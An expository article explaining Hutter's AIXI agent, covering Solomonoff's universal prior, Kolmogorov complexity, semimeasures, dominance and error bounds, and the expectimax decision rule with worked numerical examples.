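# AIXI: choosing actions by expected reward under Solomonoff's universal prior

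## The problem AIXI answers and the ideas it is built from

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that must choose actions in a world whose rules it does not know. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines decision theory, the study of rational choice, with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it mainly as an ideal against which to compare agents that can run.

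AIXI addresses the problem of how an agent should act when it faces a long series of decisions and doesn't know at the outset how its surroundings respond to its actions or which behaviour will be rewarded. The agent gets some feedback after each decision. Unlimited computing power would not solve this problem. In his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter observes that with enough computation perfect chess becomes trivial, while driving a car does not. The rules of chess fix every possible game, so a machine could search them all. Nobody has written down the corresponding rules for traffic, so the machine has nothing definite to search. Hutter offered AIXI as a way of making problems like driving as well defined as chess.

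This problem combines several difficulties. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, lists uncertainty about the rules, the need to give up reward now for more later, and the question of how much effort to spend on exploring. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online introduction to the theory, adds that an environment can contain traps from which an agent cannot recover. An agent that does not know which actions lead into a trap cannot safely learn by trying everything.

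### Actions, percepts and histories

The theory puts all such problems into one form. In each time cycle, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action.

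Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a small example, the Two Coins Game. In each cycle, a player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up when two coins are tossed. A correct guess wins $1 and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the winnings are the reward. If the player guesses 1 and sees one head, then guesses 1 again and sees two, the history is 1, (one head, $1), 1, (two heads, $0). "Always guess 1" is a policy. If the coins are fair, the environment pays $1 for a guess of 1 with probability 1/2, and for a guess of 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each.

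The agent's goal in this framework is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so this goal can cover many different tasks. An environment for chess might give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move, so the agent must learn what the game is about from very sparse feedback.

An environment may also respond to anything in the history, however long ago it happened. Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, makes a simplifying assumption, for instance that the next percept depends only on the current state and action. Doing without such assumptions makes learning harder because, as Hutter (2000) points out in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a complete history occurs at most once in an agent's lifetime. The agent can never look up an earlier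 case with exactly the same history, so it needs some principle for carrying experience over from one history to another.

### Reward now and reward later

"Collect reward" is still ambiguous, because which agent collects more can depend on how many cycles are counted. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2 per cycle, and then gets 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads 936 to 900.

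Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards count. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets this by multiplying a reward i cycles ahead by γ to the power i. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it arrives in ten cycles and about 0.004 if it arrives in a hundred. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with this γ in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead. Dividing the discounted sum of rewards by the sum of all the discount weights keeps the total between 0 and 1 if each reward is in that range. On this scale the quick agent scores 0.9 for any γ, while the explorer scores about 0.21 with γ = 0.95 and about 0.94 with γ = 0.999.

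The theory does not determine the right γ. Hutter's early reports instead gave the agent a fixed lifespan and added up the rewards without discounting, so the arbitrary choice became the length of the lifespan. Hutter called this the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He also considered a discount under which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and remarked that people of a given age seem to plan in a similar way. For theoretical purposes, he was uncomfortable with any built-in limit.

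### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

Rewards are usually uncertain, and decision theory handles this by averaging. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the standard rule is to take the option for which this sum is highest. In AIXI's case the utility is the discounted reward, and the expected discounted reward of a policy in an environment is the policy's value:

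V is the average of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) over all the ways the interaction may go.

In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, "always guess 1" has value 1/2 and "always guess 2" has value 1/4. Aslanides bases the rule of choosing actions by expected reward on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem does not specify that function, so using discounted reward is a further decision. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a version of AIXI for other utility functions.

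The probabilities in the average may describe real chance, as with dice, or only the agent's ignorance of a deterministic world. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) notes that the calculation is the same in both cases. But ignorance, unlike chance, shrinks as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying it by the probability the hypothesis gave to what the agent has just observed, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled values are the hypotheses' posterior weights.

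Suppose the player in the Two Coins Game considers two hypotheses. Either the coins are fair, or both of them land heads 80% of the time. The player starts with a weight of 10% on the biased coins. A pair of heads has probability 0.25 if the coins are fair and 0.64 if they are biased, so each pair of heads multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 2.56. If the coins come up double heads three times running, the numbers move like this:

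| Double heads so far | Weight on biased coins | Expected reward for guessing 1 | Expected reward for guessing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.38 | 0.50 |

After the third pair, the player should switch to guessing 2. The switch follows from updating the weights and maximising the average, so the player needs no separate rule for when to change strategy. In this game, the player sees both coins whatever the guess. In most environments, the action also affects what the agent observes, which makes learning harder.

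In the example, the player considered only two hypotheses and gave one of them a starting weight of 10%. Bayes' rule justifies neither choice. A player who had never thought of biased coins would have kept guessing 1 forever. Common sense can guide these choices in a game with two coins, but an agent that may face any environment needs a list of hypotheses that leaves out as little as possible and a principled way to set their starting weights.

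### Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity

In algorithmic information theory, the list is made from computer programs. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of rules for what the head does next. Turing machines are simple, but they can compute anything that a program in Python or Lisp can. Some are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it as part of their input. A universal machine is in effect a programming language, and its inputs are programs.

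The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal machine, called the reference machine. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrasts two long strings of zeros and ones. One repeats "01" a million times, and a program of a few words prints it. The other has no pattern, so the shortest program for it has to contain the whole string. Fair coin tosses would produce either string with the same probability, so program length can express the sense in which one is orderly and the other random, while probability alone cannot.

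Most strings are also patternless. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Changing the reference machine changes an object's complexity by at most a constant. A Python program will run on a Lisp machine if it is supplied with a Python interpreter written in Lisp. The complexity of any object on the Lisp machine therefore exceeds its complexity on the Python machine by at most the length of that interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. Bédard treats the constant as irrelevant because it makes no difference for long enough strings, but it can still matter for an agent that must act after a short history.

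An environment also has a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. For the Two Coins Game with fair coins, this program is very short. If the coins have a bias that takes fifty patternless digits to write down, the program must contain those digits, which adds about 166 bits.

### What each half supplies

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Ray Solomonoff used program length to assign probabilities. He asked how to continue a long sequence of symbols, and thought almost every problem of induction could be put in this form. One of his models assigns prior probabilities to sequences based on the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce them. In the later, standard form, every computable hypothesis gets some weight, and each additional bit of program length halves it. Hutter traces the ingredients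 to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, to Ockham's preference for the simpler one, and to Bayes' rule for updating.

The resulting forecasts are very good even though they assume little. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if some computable probability distribution generates the sequence, the expected squared differences between the forecasts and the true probabilities have a finite sum, even over an infinite sequence. The bound on that sum grows with the complexity of the true distribution. Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* describes this as a partial solution to the old problem of where the prior in Bayes' rule should come from, but notes that no program can compute the universal distribution.

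Hutter used backgammon and weather forecasting to show how the two theories complement each other. Backgammon players know the probabilities of the dice, so decision theory determines the best move. A weather forecaster does not know the true probabilities, but the forecast has no effect on the weather, so Solomonoff's theory applies. Neither theory alone covers poker or driving, because the agent does not know the probabilities and its actions influence what happens. Hutter extended Solomonoff's distribution to environments that respond to actions, and used it in place of the true probabilities that decision theory requires.

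In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argued that this makes AIXI complete in a way that Bayesian statistics is not, because it leaves the choice of prior to the user. The claim is fair, but someone still has to choose AIXI's reference machine, its discount or lifespan, and the sets of possible actions and percepts. These choices determine the agent's behaviour, except for how it breaks ties.

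### From 1960 to the present

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s and discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap there, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. He first presented his theory at a Caltech conference in 1960 and published it in a two-part paper in March and June 1964, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*. Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the same measure of complexity in 1965 through his interest in information, and Gregory Chaitin did so in 1966 through his interest in randomness. The weights in Solomonoff's first version added up to infinity, a technical fault that Leonid Levin and Chaitin fixed in the 1970s by requiring every program to mark its own end.

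Hutter published the first full account, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, in April 2000, and the shorter report quoted above that December. Both call the model AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for the universal distribution, and "AIXI" spells the letter out. Hutter's main claim in the December report was that he expected the model to be universally optimal, meaning that no program could solve problems or learn in significantly fewer cycles. He offered arguments for this but no proof.

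But Laurent Orseau, and then Jan Leike and Hutter, later showed that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its universal prior is badly chosen, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

The 2005 book gave the theory its standard form. Hutter used part of the book's earnings to fund prizes for the theory's open problems, including 100 to 500 euros for proving bounds on how well AIXI performs within a finite time. Hutter, Quarel and Catt followed it with a 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (May 2024), which they describe as both a prequel and a sequel because it teaches the prerequisites more gently and adds twenty years of progress. Researchers continue to develop variants, such as the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which predicts its future reward directly, without modelling the environment that produces it.

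AIXI is the agent that in every cycle takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. The expectation is an average over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones and on those that have better predicted the history so far.

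## The universal prior over environments that respond to actions

AIXI's average over environments extends a distribution that Solomonoff designed for an observer who only watches a sequence of symbols, such as bits. The distribution assigns a probability to each string that might begin the sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the standard definition, in which M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with the string x when fair coin tosses supply its input.

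The machine is a monotone Turing machine. It reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, so it can never take back a symbol it has printed, and it need not halt. More input may lead to more output, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes, but never to different output. The coin tosses produce a particular program p of |p| bits with probability 2^(−|p|), because every toss has to come out right. Adding up the programs that lead to x gives

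M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last symbol of x. Without this condition, the sum would also count every extension of p.

If a 30-bit program prints a particular million-bit string, M assigns that string a probability of at least 2^(−30), about one in a billion, whereas a million tosses of a fair coin would produce it with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

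The sum also covers sequences that involve chance. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs from samplers, which keep reading input and use it as random bits. Suppose a 10-bit instruction makes the machine copy the rest of its input to the output. For each string x of n bits, the sum then contains a program of 10 + n bits, made up of the instruction followed by x. This program contributes 2^(−10) × 2^(−n), which is a fixed weight of 2^(−10) times the probability that a fair coin produces x. The sum over programs can therefore be read as a weighted sum over probabilistic hypotheses.

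### Why the weights do not exceed one

The weights of the hypotheses must add up to at most one. If every string of bits were a program, the sum would be infinite, because there are 2^n strings of length n, each with weight 2^(−n), so each length would add 1 to the total. The corrected version of Solomonoff's theory avoids this by requiring every program to mark its own end. The set of programs is then prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another.

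Bédard illustrates this with the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Kraft's inequality is the theorem that the weights 2^(−|p|) of a prefix-free set never add up to more than 1, even if the set is infinite. The proof assigns each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The word 0 gets the interval from 0 to 1/2, 10 gets the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, and 110 and 111 get the two remaining eighths. A program of |p| bits gets an interval of length 2^(−|p|). Two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which never happens in a prefix-free set, so the lengths add up to at most 1.

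Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths. A total below 1 is harmless because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged.

### Why some probability goes missing

In an ordinary probability distribution, the probability of a string x equals the probability of x followed by 0 plus that of x followed by 1. M violates this rule because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing more. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1).

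M is therefore a semimeasure, meaning that it assigns the empty string a probability of at most 1, and each string at least as much probability as all its one-symbol continuations together. For example, a machine that prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints fair coin tosses gives 1/4 to sequences beginning with 0 and 1/4 to those beginning with 1. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that it prints nothing.

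*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that no algorithm can identify the programs that fall silent, which rules out simply discarding them. A computable prior also cannot cover all the computable sequences. Leike describes a way, due to Legg, to construct a sequence that defeats any given predictor. Each bit is whichever one the predictor considers less likely, or 1 if they are equally likely, so the predictor never gives the actual bit more than an even chance. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proves more generally that no semimeasure that a machine can compute to any desired accuracy gives every computable distribution a fixed positive share.

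The theory uses a weaker requirement, lower semicomputability, which means that a machine can approach a function's values from below. For M(x), the machine runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) each time it finds one that prints x. The running total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell at any stage how far it still has to go. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the weights 2^(−K) are also lower semicomputable. A longer search may find a shorter program, so the estimate of K can only fall and the estimated weight can only rise.

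Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, use the fact that, apart from the value on the empty string, lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly what monotone machines produce from coin tosses, so a list of all the machines is a list of all the hypotheses. Hutter also points out that the weighted mixture of all these semimeasures belongs to the same class. The class of computable distributions lacks this property, so a mixture over it would not be computable in the same sense as its members.

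Wood and colleagues prove that M keeps losing probability at every step. After any string of n symbols, it loses at least a fraction c × 2^(−K(n)) of the remaining probability, where c is a positive constant, because adding roughly K(n) bits to any program can make it stop after n symbols. Rescaling M at each step would give an ordinary probability distribution, but Hutter notes that the result is no longer lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that the loss can be interpreted as a chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but they regard semimeasures as mainly a technical device. The interpretation matters, however, when the agent has to assign a value to a history that breaks off.

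### Taking actions as input

An agent's hypotheses have to allow for its actions. The notation ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) means the probability that the environment ν returns the percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, suppose the player guesses 1 twice. The probability of seeing one head and winning $1, then seeing two heads and winning nothing, is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. If the second guess had been 2, the same percepts would have probability 0, because two heads would then have paid $1.

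AIXI's hypotheses are the *lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures*. "Conditional" means that each sequence of actions has its own semimeasure over percepts. Leike prefers "contextual" because an environment assigns no probability to actions, and so is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. "Chronological" means that the percepts up to a given cycle do not depend on later actions, so today's reward cannot depend on a guess the agent makes tomorrow. Hutter builds this into the machine by having it read an action and write a percept before it reads the next action.

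Leike and Hutter give two constructions of the mixture ξ over this class. One is a weighted sum over environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), over all environments ν in the class.

Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν's number in a list of all the environments. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) are the universal prior in its standard form. The other construction feeds coin tosses to a universal machine that also receives the actions:

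ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all minimal programs p that respond to a₁…aₜ with output beginning e₁…eₜ.

An alternative to treating actions separately is to write actions and percepts as one sequence, apply Solomonoff's distribution to the whole sequence, and condition on the actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies this joint model. A hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts both the agent's own actions and the percepts. A hypothesis that models the environment well can therefore lose weight because it models the agent poorly.

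Wyeth and Hutter show that this problem can arise even in a trivial task. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives its choice back as the reward. With actions as input, the program for this environment is very short, and the mixture learns the rule whatever the agent does. In the joint model, the probability that every reward matches its action falls to zero along some sequence of actions. Such a sequence must be uncomputable, and the joint agent might never produce it. They also prove that rescaling the joint distribution lets it learn any deterministic environment in the class. The example does not show that the joint model would fail in practice, but AIXI's mixture avoids the problem.

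### Equivalent but not equal

The two constructions of ξ can give different values on the same machine. For sequences, Wood and colleagues explain the relationship by splitting each program on a universal machine into a header, which identifies the machine to imitate, and the input for that machine. Grouping the programs by header makes M a weighted mixture in which each machine has weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its header in bits. The coin-toss construction is therefore always a weighted sum too, but its weights come from header lengths instead of K. If a machine's header takes 10 bits but the shortest program for its number takes 8, its weight is 1/1,024 in the coin-toss construction and 1/256 in the one that uses K.

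Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that any mixture with admissible weights is exactly the coin-toss distribution of some universal machine. The converse of Kraft's inequality provides headers of suitable lengths, and these define the machine. Taken over all machines and all admissible weights, the two recipes therefore produce the same set of priors. On any one machine, they agree to within a constant factor, regardless of the sequence's length. Wyeth and Hutter state that this agreement also holds for the mixture with actions. The factor can still matter early in the sequence, as it can when the reference machine changes.

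Using a fair coin to generate the input bits is also a convention. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that any computable source of bits can replace it, provided that the source gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. For any such source and any lower semicomputable semimeasure, some machine produces that semimeasure from the source's bits.

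### Dominance

The sum over environments contains no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Hence, for every environment ν in the class and every history,

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w_ν × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), where w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)).

This property is called dominance. It follows in one line, and most of what the theory can prove about learning depends on it. The factor w_ν stays fixed as the history grows. If the true environment has a complexity of 20 bits, then even after a million cycles the mixture gives the observed percepts at least 1/1,048,576 of the probability that the true environment gives them. If the mixture's probability had been 0.1% too low in every cycle, that ratio would have fallen below 10^(−434). The mixture therefore cannot keep making even small errors of this kind, so its predictions have to approach the true probabilities.

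Wood and colleagues show that some semimeasures dominate the whole class without being universal mixtures. They also note that the convergence proofs require only dominance, and leave open whether the other properties of universal mixtures offer any advantage.

### How many errors the mixture can make

For a deterministic computable sequence, dominance limits the number of wrong predictions. Suppose a predictor always names the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture. When the prediction is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, since the named symbol had at least as much. Each error therefore at least halves the probability that the mixture assigns to the sequence so far. This probability starts at 1 or less, and by dominance it never falls below 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the sequence. So the predictor makes at most K errors, even if the sequence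 is infinite.

If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 1,000 errors in total when predicting those digits. Random guessing would make about 500,000 errors in the first million digits.

Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) similarly bounds how far q, the probability the mixture gives the correct symbol in each cycle, falls short of 1. The shortfalls 1 − q add up to at most ln(1/w), which is K × ln 2, or about 693 for a complexity of 1,000 bits. Since 1 − q is never more than −ln q, the sum of the shortfalls is at most the sum of the terms −ln q. This second sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability the mixture gives the whole sequence, and by dominance it is at most ln(1/w).

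These bounds limit the number of errors but not their timing. A short program can print zeros for 2^100 steps and then switch to ones, and the predictor will probably be wrong at the switch. Such programs always keep some weight, and Leike notes that the mixture's confidence in the next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

When chance is involved, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes errors, so it is useful to compare Solomonoff's predictor with this informed one. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves that if the informed predictor makes finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's. Leike gives a sharper bound for cases in which the true probabilities stay away from 1/2. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the informed predictor always predicts heads and is wrong 30% of the time. If the coin's distribution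 has a complexity of 100 bits, Leike's bound implies that Solomonoff's predictor makes, on average, at most about 350 more errors than the informed predictor over an unlimited number of tosses.

A planning agent must predict beyond the next symbol, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the convergence results extend to predictions several steps ahead. The halving argument also works for deterministic environments that respond to actions. Whatever the agent does, the mixture wrongly predicts at most K(ν) of the percepts that the true environment ν returns. This bound covers only the actions that the agent actually takes.

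### How a percept changes the weights

After each percept, Bayes' rule gives every environment a new posterior weight:

posterior weight of ν = w_ν × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The actions appear only as input, so an environment gains or loses weight only by how well it predicts the percepts. A deterministic environment gives each percept a probability of 1 or 0, so each percept either leaves it in the mixture or removes it permanently. A program that has stopped printing is removed as soon as another percept arrives.

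Take three deterministic environments with programs of 3, 5 and 8 bits, and leave all others aside. The next percept refutes the 3-bit environment and agrees with the other two:

| Length of program | Prior weight | Share before the percept | Share after the percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 32/41 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 8/41 | 8/9 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/41 | 1/9 |

The 5-bit environment still has eight times the weight of the 8-bit one, so their shares are 8/9 and 1/9. The shares stay the same however many further percepts both environments predict, and can change only when the environments' predictions differ. If a later percept contradicts the 5-bit environment and agrees with the 8-bit one, the 8-bit environment gets all the weight.

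Complexity lowers only an environment's prior weight, so an environment with a long program can overcome the penalty by predicting better. For example, one environment might toss a fair coin in each cycle to produce a one-bit percept, while another is deterministic but has a program 1,000 bits longer. The deterministic environment starts with 2^(−1,000) times the weight of the coin environment. Each correct prediction doubles its relative weight, because the coin environment gave that percept a probability of 1/2. After 1,000 correct predictions the two weights are equal, and after 1,010 the deterministic environment has 1,024 times the weight of the coin environment.

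A program cannot gain this advantage just by containing a copy of the data. If the percepts have no pattern, a program that stores 1,000 of them must be about 1,000 bits longer than the coin program, so after it has predicted them all, the two programs have about equal weight. A longer program outweighs the coin program only if it predicts more bits than it adds in length.

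## The decision rule, step by step

The mixture ξ predicts which percepts would follow any sequence of actions. AIXI has to turn these predictions into a single number for each action it could take now. That number depends on what AIXI will do later, so it has to work out its later choices together with the present one.

### The value of a policy after a history

Partway through its life, an agent should judge a policy by the rewards still to come. For a policy π, an environment ν and a history h of t − 1 cycles, Leike defines the value as follows:

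V(π, ν, h) is the average of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …) / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …) over all the ways π and ν may continue h.

The weight on the reward in cycle t is γₜ. Setting γₜ = γᵗ gives geometric discounting, while setting γₜ to 1 up to cycle m and to 0 afterwards gives a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Past rewards do not appear because no action can change them.

Some environments stop producing percepts. Under this definition, the agent then keeps the rewards it already has and gets no more. If the agent's lifetime is ten cycles, an environment that gives a reward of 1 in each of the first nine cycles and then stops has a value of 0.9.

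The optimal value V*(ν, h) is the highest value that policies can reach or approach after h. A policy is optimal in ν if it attains V*(ν, h) after every history, including histories its own actions would never produce. AIXI is a policy that is optimal in the mixture ξ.

For example, an agent might have two buttons, Left and Right, and consider only two environments. Left gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Right always gives 1 in the good environment, which has weight 0.4, and always gives 0 in the bad environment, which has weight 0.6. With one cycle remaining, the expected reward is 0.5 for Left and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 for Right, so the agent should press Left. With two cycles remaining, the comparison is harder, because the first reward may reveal which environment the agent is in.

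### Working backwards from the last cycle

One way to find the best policy would be to list all policies and compare their values, but there are far too many. With two actions, two possible percepts and ten cycles, the agent can face 1,023 different situations, so there are 2^1,023 ways to behave. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, replaces this comparison with a calculation that handles one cycle at a time. For the mixture and a geometric discount, it has two parts:

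Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × r + γ × V*(ξ, hae)], over all percepts e

V*(ξ, h) = the largest Q(h, a) over all actions a.

Here ξ(e | h, a) is the probability the mixture gives to e as the next percept, r is the reward in e, and hae is the history extended by the action and the percept. Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally from then on. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines AIXI as the policy that takes the action with the highest Q in the mixture. With γ = 0.95, the next reward makes up 5% of Q and later rewards make up the rest.

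Each value depends on later values, so the calculation works backward from a final cycle. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, this is its last cycle. If the lifetime is infinite, we can choose a distant cycle and ignore everything after it. Leike shows that the resulting error is at most the share of the discount weight that lies beyond that cycle. With γ = 0.95 and a cutoff after 100 cycles, that share is about 0.6%.

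In the example with two cycles left, the last cycle can begin in three ways. (The figures here and below are plain sums of rewards, without discounting or rescaling.)

| What happened in the first cycle | Weight now on the good environment | Best last action | Its expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left paid 0.5 | 0.4 | Left | 0.5 |
| Right paid 1 | 1 | Right | 1 |
| Right paid 0 | 0 | Left | 0.5 |

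In the first cycle, pressing Left has an expected total reward of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and pressing Right has 0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.1. The agent therefore presses Right, although this lowers its expected reward in the first cycle from 0.5 to 0.4. It explores, even though the calculation contains no bonus for exploring, because what it learns raises its expected reward in the second cycle from 0.5 to 0.7.

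### The formula in one line

Substituting the Bellman equation into itself, cycle after cycle, gives a single expression. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* prints it for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles and no discounting. In the notation used here, the action in cycle t is

aₜ = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{eₜ₊₁} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [rₜ + … + r_m] × Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the last sum covers all programs p that respond to the actions a₁…a_m with the percepts e₁…e_m. "Arg max" means the action for which the expression after it is largest.

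The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost sum is computed for one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from the first cycle to the last. The first t − 1 cycles are the actual history, and the rest are one possible future. The sum adds up the weights of the programs that would produce these percepts in response to these actions. This sum is the coin-toss form of ξ.

The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future, from the present cycle to the last. Multiplying the bracket by the sum of weights gives the sequence's contribution to the expected reward.

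The remaining operations combine these contributions. The sum over e_m averages over the percepts that might arrive in the last cycle. The maximum over a_m then picks the best last action for each possible history of the earlier cycles. The same two operations are repeated for cycle m − 1, then m − 2, and so on back to the present. The final operation compares the actions available now. With two actions, two percepts and ten cycles to go, the calculation covers 4^10 sequences, or about a million.

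AIXI learns without a separate update step, because the innermost sum includes only programs consistent with the actual history. The formula also omits the division that would turn the remaining programs' weights into probabilities. That division would use the same number for every action, so it would not change which action is best.

The formula and the Bellman equation treat programs that stop producing output differently. The formula's innermost sum includes only programs whose output lasts until cycle m. A program that gives a reward of 1 in each of the first nine cycles and then stops before cycle m therefore contributes nothing to the formula, whereas the Bellman equation counts the nine rewards. Leike uses the Bellman equation, as does the rest of the theory described here.

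### Why maximising and averaging alternate

Hutter notes that the maxima and sums have to follow the order of events, much as in minimax, the standard way to search for moves in chess. A minimax program assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. AIXI instead averages over the possible percepts, so this kind of search is called *expectimax*.

The order of the maxima and sums determines what the agent knows when it makes each choice. A maximum to the right of a sum over percepts represents a choice the agent makes after seeing the percept. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance.

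Another mistake is to put the sum over environments too far to the left. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the classical formula with this sum outside all the later maxima. Each later action is then the best one for a particular environment, as if somebody were going to tell the agent after its first action which environment it is in. In the Left and Right example with two cycles left, the three orders give these values:

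| Order of operations | Left first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions fixed in advance | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| AIXI's alternating order | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Sum over environments outside the later maximum | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Only AIXI's order leads the agent to try Right. An agent that fixes both actions in advance cannot use what it learns, so it gains nothing by exploring. An agent that expects to be told the answer has no reason to give up immediate reward to learn it. In the last row, the second cycle is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 whatever the agent does first, so the agent takes the higher immediate reward.

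### The value of one policy is an average

For a fixed policy, the sum over environments can go anywhere. The policy's value under the mixture is the average of its values in the single environments, weighted by their posterior weights:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h), over all environments ν.

Here w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν after h. To prove this, take any continuation f of the history that runs up to some cycle k. Write ν(h) for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h when the agent takes the actions in h, and ν(hf) for the same probability with the continuation added. Since ξ is the weighted sum of the environments, the mixture's probability for f, given h, is

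ξ(hf) / ξ(h) = Σ w_ν × ν(hf) / ξ(h) = Σ [w_ν × ν(h) / ξ(h)] × [ν(hf) / ν(h)].

The first bracket is the posterior weight of ν, and the second is the probability ν gives to f after h. Environments with ν(h) = 0 contribute nothing and can be left out. The mixture's probability for any continuation is therefore the posterior-weighted average of the environments' probabilities. A policy that chooses some actions at random multiplies both sides by the same factor.

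The expected reward in cycle k is the sum, over all continuations, of each continuation's probability times its reward in that cycle. Under the mixture, it is therefore the same weighted average of the expected rewards in the environments. Adding up the cycles with their discount weights gives the result. The order of the sums can be swapped because no term is negative. Leike and Hutter prove the same statement through the Bellman equation, by showing that it holds in this cycle if it holds in the next. They call this "induction from infinity", and it works because the remaining discount weight shrinks to zero.

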